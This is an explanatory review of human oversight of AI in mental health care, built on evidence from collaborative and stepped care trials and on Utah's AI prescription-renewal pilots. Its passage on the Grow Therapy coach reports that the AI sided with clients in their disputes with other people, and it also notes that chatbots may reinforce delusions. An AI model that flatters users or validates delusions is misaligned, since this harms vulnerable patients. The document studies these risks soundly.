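# Human oversight of AI in high-stakes care: evidence from collaborative and stepped care

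## Collaborative care, stepped care and the place of AI in them

Collaborative care is a way of treating depression, anxiety and other common mental disorders within a family practice. A care manager, often a nurse or social worker, keeps in regular contact with patients and tracks their symptoms. A psychiatrist supervises the care manager and advises on treatment, usually without meeting the patients, and the family doctor prescribes. In stepped care, a patient starts with the least intensive treatment that is likely to help and moves to a more intensive one if it doesn't. Both approaches allow a small number of specialists to serve a large number of patients.

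Collaborative care is almost three decades old, and *Integrating Patient Choice and Collaborative Care Managers to Implement eHealth Tools*, a 2025 pilot study, reports that more than 80 randomised trials support it. Companies have now begun to give AI systems similar front-line work, and someone has to decide how clinicians should oversee them. In the trials, people supervised other people, so applying the findings to AI relies partly on analogy, and the analogy needs checking wherever a conclusion depends on it.

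### Who does what

*Characteristics of Effective Collaborative Care for Treatment of Depression* (Coventry, Hudson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 74 trials of programmes that met four criteria. A doctor and at least one other health professional shared the care. They followed a structured plan, such as a treatment protocol. Follow-up appointments were scheduled, so patients did not have to ask for them. The professionals also had a way to communicate about the patient, such as case meetings or shared notes. In 47 of the 85 comparisons in these trials, the care manager came from a mental health profession; in the other 38, the care manager had little mental health training beyond what the trial provided.

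The AIMS Center, a group at the University of Washington that trains clinics in the model, describes the care manager as the person who follows up with patients, alerts the doctor when someone is not improving and carries messages between the doctor and the psychiatric consultant. The consultant has an advisory role and may suggest a different treatment, ask the doctor to see the patient in person, or advise on patients who need specialist services.

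### One patient, from screening to discharge

The AIMS Center teaches care managers with an invented patient, Mina Patil, whose case shows how the parts of collaborative care work together (*AIMS Caseload Tracker Practice Scenario*, 2023).

Mina, a student, sees a family doctor about fatigue, headaches and an upset stomach. The clinic has her fill in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on nine symptoms of depression. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27, and the ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Clinics that run collaborative care give every patient a screening test like this at least once a year, according to the Meadows Mental Health Policy Institute's *Collaborative Care Model Adult Clinical Workflow* (2026). Mina scores 18, which counts as moderately severe. The doctor explains the programme, and the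 care manager comes into the room to introduce herself.

A week later the two meet for a full assessment. Mina scores 18 again, with a zero on the ninth question. Two years earlier she took citalopram, an antidepressant, which worked, and she stopped once she felt fine. She would like to take it again and turns down therapy because college leaves her no time. The care manager enters both scores in the registry and flags Mina for the consultant, because the doctor will need advice on the dose.

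A registry can be a simple spreadsheet. The AIMS Center's *Collaborative Care Registry Design Considerations* (2023) recommends a version that lists every patient on the caseload with their first and latest scores, the dates of the last contact and the last case discussion, and flags for safety risk and for review. The care manager can sort it by any column. It produces a reminder every two weeks for anyone scoring 10 or more. It can also count the patients who are not improving and whom nobody has discussed with the consultant for two months, which helps check the supervision as much as the patients' progress.

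The weekly caseload review takes place three days after the assessment. The care manager and consultant look over the whole registry, then focus on patients who are new, are not responding to treatment or have stopped turning up. A consultant needs two to four hours for a caseload of 60 to 100 people, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *More about Collaborative Care*. The consultant recommends 20 mg of citalopram a day for Mina because it helped her before. He has never met her and knows about her only through the care manager and the record. The family doctor then decides whether to prescribe it. She does so if she agrees with the advice, or sees Mina first if she has doubts.

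Mina picks up the drug but misses her phone appointment. The registry puts her on the reminders page, and the care manager reaches her nine days after the missed call. Mina sounds quite depressed and declines to do the questionnaire, so that day's entry has no score, though the care manager has learned something a score might not have shown. The care manager persuades her to come in. Mina scores 14 at that visit and 7 two weeks later.

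Programmes usually aim for either response or remission. The Meadows Mental Health Policy Institute defines response as a fall of 10 points or of half the starting score, and remission as a score below 5. Mina has reached response and is a little short of remission. She has done so on her first treatment, which is unusual. The care manager tells her at the outset that most patients need at least one change of plan, and that two or three are common. If her score had stayed at 18, she would have come up again at caseload review, and the consultant would have proposed something else. *Current state of research on psychotherapy for home-living vulnerable older adults* (Tegeler, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes IMPACT, a well-known American trial in which patients began with either medication or a short talking treatment from the care manager, and the team switched or combined the two when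 a patient did not respond.

Contact with Mina drops to one call a month. She does not answer in August, two weeks later, or in September, and the care manager closes the case by voicemail. In November the doctor reports that Mina stopped her tablets months ago and that her depression has come back worse after a knee injury. She re-enters the programme. Her last score in the registry had been good, and nobody could have told from the scores alone whether a patient had recovered or had stopped answering the phone.

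### Stepped care, and how it differs

The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a treatment guideline for depression, describes stepped care as a sequence of increasingly intensive treatments. Patients usually start at the lowest step that evidence supports for their illness, and move up or down according to criteria the service sets in advance. People with severe or high-risk illness may start higher. The guideline contrasts this with stratified care, in which the service matches each patient's initial treatment to the severity and complexity of the case.

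A Dutch-style ladder of four steps appears in the trial design *Collaborative stepped care for anxiety disorders in primary care*.

The trial's plan starts patients on guided self-help, followed if needed by cognitive behavioural therapy, then antidepressants, and finally an adjusted prescription or a referral to specialists. After each step the care manager measures anxiety with a questionnaire. Patients in remission go on to relapse prevention, and the rest go up a step. The course takes between 12 and 34 weeks. The plan depends on the questionnaire results, because without them a patient who wasn't benefiting from self-help would stay on it.

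Stepped care determines which treatment comes next, while collaborative care determines who gives it, who checks on progress and who advises them. A service can have either without the other. A clinic could offer treatment in steps without a consultant to advise its staff, and Mina's care manager offered her medication, therapy or both at the initial assessment, without a set sequence of steps. In practice the two mostly go together. The German trial report *Guideline-based stepped and collaborative care for patients with depression* describes the combination as usual, and rates the evidence for collaborative care as robust and that for stepped care as promising but less conclusive. In Denmark, the care managers in *Collaborative Care Versus Consultation Liaison for Patients With Depression or Anxiety Disorders* followed stepped care algorithms within a collaborative team. *Closing the treatment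 gap for mental, neurological and substance use disorders* notes that some programmes are called "collaborative stepped care".

### Three places for AI

In this kind of care, an AI system can assist a clinician by drafting notes, searching records or flagging patients for review, while the clinician decides what to do. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, published in 2026, describes AI that tracks referrals and missed appointments for primary care teams and drafts their documentation, which a clinician must verify. An AI system at the University of Wisconsin, which the AHRQ Integration Academy lists among early research projects, uses the records of adult inpatients to screen them for opioid use disorder.

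AI can also deal with the patient directly while a clinician supervises. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 350,000 conversations with the coach over ten months. The client's own therapist can read the chats, receives an alert when a second AI model detects a serious safety concern, and can switch the coach off. The coach has a narrower job than a care manager because its instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or change a treatment plan. Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise it or collaborate with it. The paper reports no trial of whether clients' health improved.

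In the third position, AI is a stand-alone service with no clinician involved. People use ChatGPT this way when they talk to it about their troubles instead of seeing a therapist. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* compares such use to an "over-the-counter" therapy, available to anyone without formal approval or rigorous testing. It cites a survey in which 80 per cent found ChatGPT an effective alternative to in-person therapy, but cautions that this measures satisfaction, not clinical effect. The Steinberg Institute's *AI and mental health* (2026) also describes a fast-growing supply of chatbots and companions built specifically for therapy-like conversation.

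### In the loop and on the loop

Two terms are common in debates about supervising such systems. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every output or decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts alone while people monitor its overall performance, investigate cases flagged by alerts and intervene when needed. Scult and colleagues defend the second arrangement for their coach, arguing that clinicians who read hundreds of mostly harmless chats will miss the rare bad one.

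Collaborative care uses both kinds of oversight. The consultant is on the loop because he reads a registry and discusses the patients who stand out, but hears none of the care manager's phone calls. The family doctor is in the loop for medication because no prescription goes out until she agrees to it. A service can therefore use different oversight for different decisions, depending on how much harm a single wrong decision could do.

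Human oversight can also shift from approving each decision to checking a sample as a system builds up a record. Utah has agreed to let Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce's terms require a physician to review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. The physician must agree with the AI more than 98 per cent of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians then review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions have gone out, with agreement above 99 per cent required, and after that they check a random sample each month. Agreement with a physician is a limited test, since both can make the same mistake, but the company must also report complaints and harm to patients.

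Constantin (2026) reports in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the Legion pilot had not begun as of 2 December 2026 and that the company planned to start it by the end of the year. A broader pilot by the company Doctronic has run since January. It covers 192 drugs, including some for depression, with physicians reviewing the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In April, Utah's medical board asked the state to halt the Doctronic pilot, but officials declined.

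Experts writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences disagree about how long AI should require a human in the loop. Arthur Kleinman holds that AI should never operate independently of clinical judgement. Hank Greely would require a human until developers show that care without one is at least as good. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team tested the therapy chatbot Therabot with human monitoring, thinks no generative AI is ready to work alone in mental health care today.

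### Who counts as vulnerable

The users who matter most here are those whom a missed warning or a bad answer could gravely harm, first among them people at risk of suicide. Collaborative care accepts these patients. *Suicide risk remission in collaborative care* describes a programme in which doctors refer some patients they already know to be at risk, and staff discover the risk in others during treatment. People with psychosis are also vulnerable, because a chatbot that agrees too readily may strengthen a delusion. So are minors, who can use general chatbots without any adult knowing.

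People with no other care are easier to overlook. Mina's family doctor noticed her relapse after the care manager had lost touch, but someone whose only support is a chatbot has no one else to notice. These people also have the most to gain from a cheap service that is always available, and Utah's officials make that argument for their pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce reports that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care.

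### The analogy and its weak points

The central analogy puts an AI system in the care manager's role and a clinician in the consultant's. The AI talks with patients and records their scores, a registry flags patients who are not improving, and the clinician reviews their cases and advises. Grow Therapy's coach fits this only partly, because the supervising therapist knows the client, which a psychiatric consultant seldom does. Also, a separate group of clinicians at the company looks for patterns across many clients.

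An AI system is least like a care manager where supervision depends on the character of the person supervised. Mina's care manager knew that someone else should decide the dose, and was worried enough about the severity of Mina's depression to want an early appointment. An AI system asks for help only as well as its designers have taught it to, and it may be fluent and wrong in the very cases where a person would hesitate. A care manager also shares responsibility for what happens to patients. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (2026) observes that AI cannot be solely accountable, so the burden falls on clinicians and organisations. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello notes that courts have yet to work out who is liable when AI prescribing goes wrong. Faults in a model can also spread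 further, since a care manager's bad habit affects the hundred or so people on one caseload, while a model's fault can recur with every user. Scult and colleagues found that their coach sided with clients in quarrels with other people, and traced part of the problem to how much earlier conversation the model could draw on. They shortened that memory for the whole system, and the coach's scores on this point improved. No consultant could correct every care manager in a country with one change, but a therapist reading a single client's chats might never have noticed the pattern.

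## Scheduled supervision of care managers and its effect on patients

The psychiatric consultant in Mina's case recommended a drug for someone he had never met. There is less evidence than one might expect that patients benefit when a specialist reviews the caseload at fixed times. Many trials have confirmed that collaborative care as a whole has a modest benefit, and most of the programmes in those trials scheduled supervision. But patients also received a care manager, a treatment plan, repeated questionnaires and often a talking therapy, so the effect of supervision is hard to isolate.

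### Weekly review in IMPACT and CADET

The IMPACT trial, whose one-year results appeared in 2002, enrolled 1,801 depressed people aged 60 or over at 18 clinics across the United States. About half received a year of collaborative care and the rest usual care. *Long term outcomes from the IMPACT randomised trial for depressed elderly patients* (Hunkeler, Katon and colleagues, 2006) reports that the care manager, usually a nurse, reviewed patients with a psychiatrist each week, and the two adjusted treatment according to a stepped care protocol. The psychiatrists saw only about 10 per cent of the patients themselves, mostly people who were not responding.

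The protocol defined the decisions the team made at these meetings. According to *Effect of collaborative depression treatment on risk for diabetes*, a nine-year follow-up of the trial, patients who had not responded to their first treatment after 8 to 12 weeks switched to another or added a second one, and persistent depression led to a psychiatric consultation. If another 6 to 10 weeks passed without remission, the team considered further drug changes, more therapy, other mental health services or hospital. In most weeks, most patients would have been partway through a step, so the team would not have needed to make a decision about everyone at each weekly meeting.

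After 12 months, depression scores had fallen by at least half in 45 per cent of the collaborative care group, against 18 per cent of those in usual care. Clinics had to offer the programme to four people for one extra person to respond. This figure, the number needed to treat, rose to 6 at 18 months and 9 at 24 months, so the advantage shrank but persisted after the programme ended. The collaborative care group also received more treatment. During the first year, 70 per cent used psychotherapy or specialist mental health care, against 25 per cent in usual care, and 73 per cent took antidepressants, against 57 per cent. Hunkeler and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their study design which parts of the programme produced the lasting benefit.

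*Clinical effectiveness of collaborative care for depression in UK primary care (CADET)* (Richards, Hill and colleagues, 2013) tested a shorter programme with 581 adults from family practices in Bristol, London and Manchester. The trial randomised whole practices so that the new methods would not spread to patients in usual care. The care managers were mental health workers already employed in primary care. They had little professional training and received five extra days of it for the trial. They were to contact each patient 6 to 12 times over 14 weeks, mostly by phone.

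Care managers in CADET had weekly supervision from a specialist, who might be a clinical psychologist, a psychiatrist, an academic family doctor with an interest in mental health or a senior nurse psychotherapist. Software reminded care managers and supervisors to discuss every patient at least once a month. It also alerted supervisors to patients who were not responding to treatment, so a supervisor could learn of these cases even if the care manager did not raise them. This is probably the feature of CADET most worth copying when the front-line worker is an AI system, since such a system may not detect its own failures.

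At four months, the average PHQ-9 score was 11.1 in collaborative care and 12.7 in usual care. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was 1.33 points on the 27-point scale, and at 12 months it was 1.36. These differences were small, but by 12 months 56 per cent of collaborative care patients had dropped below the threshold for depression, compared with 40 per cent in usual care. The other 44 per cent of collaborative care patients were still above it despite weekly supervision. Anxiety scores did not differ reliably between the groups.

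Care managers in both trials had weekly supervision, but the results were quite different, so weekly supervision does not guarantee a large effect. To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. CADET's benefit at four months was 0.26 standard deviations, while the 12-month scores from IMPACT work out at about 0.6. Treatment in IMPACT lasted a year, and Richards and colleagues note that its care managers were more highly qualified. In CADET, 15 per cent of patients attended no sessions, and the average patient spent only about three hours in total with a care manager.

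CADET's supervisors were also senior members of the research team. Richards and colleagues call the supervision minimal and say it is unclear how far it would generalise beyond the trial. People who helped design a treatment know it unusually well and have reason to want it to succeed. The same caution would apply to results from an AI service whose developers supplied the supervising clinicians.

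### Comparing trials with scheduled and ad hoc supervision

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of supervision by comparing trials. One method is meta-regression, which treats each trial as one data point and tests whether trials with a given feature tend to report larger benefits. Bower and colleagues' *Collaborative care for depression in primary care* (2006) used this method and identified specialist supervision as a key predictor of improvement in depressive symptoms. Others included the professional background of staff and systematic identification of patients, for example through screening.

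*An Evidence Roadmap for Implementation of Integrated Behavioral Health* summarises what appears to be the same analysis, which covered 34 studies and tested eight features. Regular, planned supervision was one of four features that were "at least marginal predictors" of symptoms when tested together, which suggests a borderline result. The same team's companion review, *Collaborative care for depression* (Gilbody, Bower and Fletcher, 2006), covered 37 trials with 12,355 patients and again found a relation between the size of the benefit and the method of supervision. The two reviews must share many trials, so the second adds little independent support. *Effectiveness of service linkages in primary mental health care*, a narrative review, adds that psychiatrists supervised in most of the studies, and that it was unclear whether their expertise or their profession mattered.

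Coventry and colleagues returned to the question in 2014 with more than twice as many trials. They contrasted 52 comparisons in which supervision was scheduled, such as weekly, with 29 in which it had no regular pattern. Across all the trials, collaborative care reduced depressive symptoms by 0.28 standard deviations. In the results below, negative values mean fewer symptoms.

When Coventry and colleagues looked at supervision alone, the average benefit was 0.12 standard deviations larger in trials with scheduled supervision than in trials with ad hoc supervision (coefficient -0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval -0.23 to -0.02). The interval just excludes zero. On the conversion they use elsewhere in the paper, a difference of 0.12 is roughly 0.7 of a point on the PHQ-9.

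This first figure may overstate the effect of supervision. If programmes with scheduled supervision are also more likely to include a talking therapy, their patients might do better because of the therapy. Coventry and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that also accounted for therapy, how each trial recruited patients and whether it targeted people with a chronic physical illness. The coefficient for supervision shrank to -0.08, about half a PHQ-9 point, with an interval of -0.19 to 0.02. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with scheduled supervision adding nothing, but also with an extra benefit of 0.19, which would be large beside an overall effect of 0.28.

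The two figures are best read together. The drop from -0.12 to -0.08 is small relative to the uncertainty in both estimates, so the second analysis did not show that supervision is useless. But Coventry and colleagues tested ten features at a lenient threshold without correcting for the number of tests, and they acknowledge that about one test in ten could give a misleading result for this reason. Only psychological therapy remained a statistically significant predictor in the combined analysis, at -0.11. Eight years earlier, Gilbody and colleagues had found that adding brief psychotherapy made no substantial difference, so the apparent active ingredients have already changed once as more trials became available.

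Coventry and colleagues offer a plausible account of how regular supervision could help. Few patients respond to 20 mg of citalopram, the dose Mina started on, and only about 40 per cent reach remission on a full dose of an antidepressant. A care manager who has no fixed time to discuss the patients who don't reach remission may let an ineffective treatment continue. In scheduled supervision, the specialist can suggest a higher dose, an added therapy or a switch.

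If this account is right, the benefit of supervision would have to come from better choices of dose and treatment, not simply from more people taking antidepressants. The review by Coventry and colleagues found no relation between scheduled supervision and antidepressant use, and in CADET about three quarters of the patients in each group were on antidepressants at four months. Most trials did not record how often dose or treatment changed.

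Supervision may also make care managers better at their work. Coventry and colleagues cite research in which supervised therapists became more confident and competent, and care managers can apply what they learn from one case to later patients. An AI system does not learn from a case review in this way unless someone changes its instructions or training. The trials do not separate the benefit of correcting a patient's treatment from the benefit of teaching the care manager, so even a firm estimate of the effect of supervising human care managers could overstate the effect of the same meetings with AI.

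Individual trials also fit the pattern poorly. Richards and colleagues cite trials in Santiago, Chile, and Goa, India, as having larger effects than CADET, yet Coventry and colleagues classed the supervision in both as ad hoc. That classification is also open to dispute, because Whitfield, Owens and colleagues (2023), in *Successful ingredients of effective Collaborative Care programs in low- and middle-income countries*, list the Goa programme among those in which a psychiatrist regularly advised the care manager, the doctor or both. The two reviews used different definitions, and published descriptions of supervision are often too brief to decide between them.

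### Measuring the parts of collaborative care

In a larger and more recent analysis, *Effective Components of Collaborative Care for Depression in Primary Care*, Schillok, Gensichen and colleagues (2025) used individual records of 20,046 patients from 35 trials. This let them adjust for each patient's age, sex and initial severity, whereas earlier reviewers had mostly worked from trial averages. Four to six months after patients joined a trial, collaborative care had reduced depression by 0.20 standard deviations compared with usual care.

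Schillok and colleagues then examined which components were associated with larger benefits. They first scored every programme on five criteria. Four came from Coventry and colleagues' definition of collaborative care, such as scheduled follow-up and communication between professionals. Schillok and colleagues added the fifth, the involvement of patients and families. Programmes that scored high on one of the criteria usually scored high on another (a correlation of 0.61), so the analysis could not easily separate their effects, and the results became hard to interpret.

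To get round this, the team ran a principal component analysis, which groups items that tend to occur together. It produced four components. The strongest, which they named therapeutic treatment strategy, had a coefficient of -0.07. Its main items were psychotherapy that follows a manual and the involvement of family or friends. The other three, each with a coefficient of -0.04, were patient-centred care, integrated mental healthcare and measurement-based care (tracking symptoms systematically and adjusting treatment accordingly).

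Each number is an estimate of how much lower depression scores tended to be where a programme implemented that component more intensively. The numbers are not shares of the overall -0.20 and should not be added up. The components are also provisional, because the analysis was not part of the registered plan and the researchers used the same trials to form the groups and to estimate their effects. Another set of trials might sort the items differently. Some selection bias is also likely, because the data covered 57 per cent of eligible patients and teams that had run more intensive programmes were more likely to share theirs.

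The main limitation for supervision is that the model does not include it as a separate component. Schillok and colleagues scored meetings between professionals, but their final model combines such items with others, so it gives no separate estimate for weekly caseload review. The result for measurement-based care does suggest some caution about software. Regular questionnaires and automatic prompts are the parts of collaborative care that an AI service can reproduce most easily, and on this evidence they account for a small part of the difference between better and worse programmes.

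### When supervision thins out

All these comparisons depend on researchers' descriptions of their supervision, and staff may not follow the schedule in a protocol. The Danish Collabri Flex trials are useful here because the team counted the supervision that took place. Curth, Hjorthøj and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of collaborative care versus consultation liaison for anxiety disorders*, report on 389 people with depression and 302 with anxiety disorders. Care managers with the equivalent of a year's training in cognitive behavioural therapy treated half of them. A psychiatrist was to supervise the care managers' cases every second week, and a psychologist was to supervise their therapy just as often.

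Over a treatment period of a little under four months, the psychiatrist and care managers discussed the average patient 0.4 times in the depression trial and 0.3 times in the anxiety trial, counting both scheduled and informal conversations. At least 60 per cent of patients in the depression trial were therefore never discussed. Under CADET's rule of one discussion a month, they would have discussed each patient three or four times.

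Supervision also became less frequent as the project neared its end, and the psychiatrist and the psychologist had fewer hours available. Reviewers rated how closely the team followed the model as good in September 2018 but only fair in October 2019.

The patients nonetheless did well. After six months, depression scores were 0.50 standard deviations lower in collaborative care than in the comparison group, and the difference for anxiety in the other trial was 0.34. These results do not establish that frequent case discussion is unnecessary, even with care managers as well trained as these. A specialist had discussed every patient's diagnosis with the care manager before treatment began, and the psychologist's supervision of therapy provided separate help. The published outcomes also combine patients from the whole period, so they do not show whether those who arrived as supervision became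 less frequent did any worse.

In the comparison group, family doctors could consult the care manager and the psychiatrist on request, but they discussed these patients with care managers less than they discussed the patients in collaborative care. Making a specialist available evidently does not ensure that the specialist hears about a case. The comparison group had weaker results, but this does not prove that the lack of scheduled discussion harmed anyone, because these patients also went without the care manager's therapy.

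An organisation that promises regular clinical review of an AI service could fail to provide it, as the Danish project did, particularly after launch, when senior clinicians move on to other work. It would need to count the reviews that take place and the users they cover. The AIMS Center's registry already does something similar by counting patients who are overdue for discussion.

### Why the trials cannot isolate supervision

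A trial is a fair test of a programme because patients are assigned to it at random, but research teams chose whether their programmes would schedule supervision. A team that could afford weekly supervision may also have trained its care managers better or tried harder to reach patients who missed appointments. Analysts can adjust only for differences that appear in the published reports. Coventry and colleagues could not adjust for how severe patients' depression was or how much therapy they received, because too few trials reported either in a usable form.

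Comparing averages can also mislead, because trials with scheduled supervision could have better results overall even if the patients whom supervisors discussed fared no better than the others. Coventry and colleagues call this the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. Schillok and colleagues had individual records, but their data described supervision and the other components by programme, so they had much the same problem.

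Whitfield and colleagues reviewed 20 programmes in low- and middle-income countries and found that the effective ones typically held regular, structured meetings to review the caseload. According to their lists, a psychiatrist consulted regularly in eight of the ten randomised programmes that improved their main outcome, and in two of the five that did not. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because with so few programmes, different results in one or two could change the pattern. Whitfield and colleagues also warn that finding several components in successful programmes does not show which of them, if any, a programme needs.

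A direct test would randomly assign care managers to weekly or monthly review and keep everything else the same. None of the collaborative care trials described here did that. Some randomised evidence comes from ordinary psychotherapy, in a trial Bambling and colleagues published in 2006. Clients with major depression saw therapists who either did or did not have supervision. Coventry and colleagues cite the trial as a sign that supervision possibly improves outcomes in brief treatment. But it compared supervision with none, and it studied therapists treating individual clients rather than care managers with a caseload, so it provides little evidence about how often a specialist should go through a registry.

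Programmes that rely on lay counsellors, people without professional training in mental health, depend so heavily on supervision that they seldom go without it, which makes its effect hard to study. *Lay Counselor Delivery of Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (TF-CBT)* reviews ten trials, all of which supervised their counsellors throughout treatment. Of the eight trials that reported how often supervision took place, seven held it weekly, so there is almost no variation to study. One trial planned to move to monthly supervision, with fewer in-person meetings, once the programme entered routine delivery.

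Other researchers are looking for cheaper forms of supervision. *Understanding Lay Counselor Perspectives on Mobile Phone Supervision in Kenya* reports counsellors' views, gathered as part of a larger study of whether mobile phones could supplement or replace meetings in person. *Peer supervision for assuring the quality of non-specialist provider delivered psychological intervention* (Singla, Ratjen and colleagues, 2019) examined whether 26 lay women treating perinatal depression in Goa could learn to judge one another's counselling as reliably as experts do. Work like this may make supervision affordable where specialists are scarce, but it was not designed to show whether patients do better with more supervision.

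Schillok and colleagues recommend factorial trials, which vary two or more components at once. A simple version would have four groups, with therapy or no therapy and weekly or monthly review. With human care managers this is expensive, and staff may apply what they learn from supervision in one group to patients in another. An AI service could run such a trial more easily, since every user can have the same system while cases are randomly assigned to different frequencies of clinician review. Until someone does this, the case for weekly review rests on custom and clinical good sense.

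### Patients at high risk

Collaborative care programmes treat people at risk of suicide, but the trials that established the model mostly excluded those at greatest risk. CADET and IMPACT excluded acutely suicidal patients and people with psychosis or bipolar disorder. Collabri Flex excluded people at high risk of suicide or with a current psychotic illness. If a company cited these results to support an AI service for people in crisis, its evidence would come from trials that excluded such people.

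There is some evidence on suicidal thoughts among the depressed patients whom trials did accept. Grigoroglou, van der Feltz-Cornelis and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of collaborative care in reducing suicidal ideation*, combined individual records of 11,165 people from 28 trials. They measured suicidal thoughts by one question on each trial's depression questionnaire, such as the ninth question of the PHQ-9, four to six months after patients joined. Suicidal thoughts were slightly less frequent or severe with collaborative care than with usual care. The difference is -0.11 standard deviations in the paper's abstract and -0.13 in its results section, roughly half the effect reviewers have found for depression as a whole. The benefit was somewhat larger in programmes with a recognised psychological treatment (-0.15) and among people over 65 (-0.18).

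This is mildly reassuring. If care that a specialist oversees but does not deliver increased suicidal thinking on average, an analysis of this size would probably have detected it. But suicide attempts and deaths are too rare for trials like these to compare, and a single questionnaire item is a poor substitute for either. A small average improvement could come entirely from people with passing thoughts of death, with no change among the few in serious danger. Grigoroglou and colleagues also had data for only 41 per cent of the participants in eligible trials, and had to estimate the follow-up answers of about a fifth of the people they analysed.

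Psychosis is different because some programmes have set out to treat it. Five of the 20 that Whitfield and colleagues reviewed were for people with schizophrenia, psychosis or other more serious disorders, and in three randomised trials, such programmes improved the main outcome. The more recent of these studies emphasised links between the clinic and family- or community-based services. They offer little support for leaving a person with psychosis alone with a chatbot, even if a psychiatrist reads its records every week.

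Weekly review is also too slow for emergencies. It suits problems that develop over weeks, such as an antidepressant that is not working. If a patient becomes suicidal the day after a meeting, the next one is six days away, and under CADET's rule the patient's case might not be reviewed for several weeks unless someone raised it sooner. The trials did not rely on the meetings for emergencies. In IMPACT, patients whom staff found to be at high risk of suicide received extra clinical attention whichever trial group they were in. An AI service that adopts scheduled review would likewise need a separate, much faster way to reach a human.

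## Human support for automated therapy

Computerised cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is older than today's chatbots. Patients work through online lessons that teach skills such as noticing and questioning unhelpful thoughts. Some services provide only the lessons, while others also have a person phone or write to patients. Researchers have tested both versions in randomised trials. These trials are a closer precedent for overseeing AI than trials with human care managers, because software delivers the treatment.

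The person supporting an automated therapy program may encourage patients to continue, correct the treatment when it isn't working, and intervene when someone is in danger. Researchers have learned a fair amount about encouraging patients, much less about correcting treatment, and almost nothing about responding to danger.

### An online course with care managers

*Effectiveness of Online Collaborative Care for Treating Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Rollman, Herbeck Belnap and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of computerised CBT within a collaborative care programme. The researchers recruited 704 patients from 26 primary care offices linked to the University of Pittsburgh. All had scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or on the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety. The researchers randomly assigned 301 patients to Beating the Blues, an online course, with support from a care manager, 302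 to the same course and support plus an online support group, and 101 to their doctor's usual care. The course had eight 50-minute sessions, and care managers encouraged patients to complete one every week or two.

The two care managers had psychology degrees and experience in mental health research. Patients filled in both questionnaires at the start of each session. The care manager could use an online portal to see their scores, completed sessions and the problems they had chosen to work on. Care managers emailed patients personal feedback and phoned those who had not improved or were not logging in regularly. Tracking log-ins mattered because a patient who stopped opening sessions also stopped adding scores to the portal.

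In *Predictors of Use and Drop Out From a Web-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a later analysis of the same trial, Rotondi, Herbeck Belnap and colleagues (2024) report that when a patient failed to improve or got worse, the care manager contacted them to discuss other treatments. As is usual in collaborative care, a team that included a psychiatrist advised on medication and referral at a weekly case review, and the patient's own doctor decided whether to take the advice. There was a faster process for suicidal thoughts. If a patient reported them on the PHQ-9, the software notified the care manager, and a computerised protocol guided staff on how urgently to act.

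After six months, patients who had the course and a care manager scored 2.43 points lower on a depression scale than patients in usual care (95 per cent confidence interval 0.69 to 4.16). They scored 2.30 points lower on an anxiety scale (0.4 to 4.21). Both scales set the American average at 50 and the standard deviation at 10, and these patients had started at about 62 for depression. The depression benefit was about a quarter of the general population's standard deviation, or nearly 0.4 of the patients' own, which was smaller. Rollman and colleagues consider this effect similar to those in earlier collaborative care trials. Mental health-related quality of life, the trial's main outcome, did not differ reliably between the two groups. By 12 months the gap in depression and anxiety had closed, because the usual care group had improved too.

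The support group added no measurable benefit. The trial was mainly meant to test the group, which is why so few patients were in usual care. Everyone who received the course also had a care manager, so the results show that the combination helped for a time but not how much the care managers contributed. Patients did better by about half a point on the depression scale for each session they completed, but this may be because people who are already recovering find it easier to keep going.

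### The same course with 23 seconds of contact a week

British researchers tested Beating the Blues with much less human contact in the REEACT trial, published in 2015. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* reports that patients offered the course did no better at four months than patients in usual care. The odds ratio was 1.19 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.88), where 1 means no difference. MoodGYM, a free course, also did no better than usual care (0.98, interval 0.62 to 1.56).

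Staff in REEACT phoned patients every week to encourage them to complete the course. Rotondi and colleagues, who appear to describe the same trial, report an average of 23 seconds of contact a week, or between six and seven minutes over four months. Many of the calls must have gone unanswered or ended almost immediately. Rollman and colleagues report that the staff did not monitor symptoms or send treatment advice to doctors, and that the typical patient completed fewer than two sessions. In Pittsburgh, patients who completed at least one session averaged 5.4.

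The Pittsburgh care managers may not explain the whole difference between the two trials, which took place in different health systems with different patients. The care managers also gave more encouragement and changed treatment when it failed, so even a fair comparison could not separate the effects of encouragement from those of changing treatment.

### Guided and unguided courses compared

For *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2021), Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues obtained individual records for 9,751 people from 39 trials and could analyse 8,107 of them, from 36 trials. In guided courses, a professional or a trained layperson gave support with the therapy itself. Unguided courses could include automatic messages and technical help.

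Only five of the 39 trials compared guided and unguided courses directly, so the researchers used a network meta-analysis, which adds indirect evidence. If one trial compares a guided course with a waiting list and another compares an unguided course with a waiting list, the two results together give an estimate of how the two courses compare. The estimate is fair only if the trials are otherwise alike, and the researchers found no systematic differences that would rule out the comparison.

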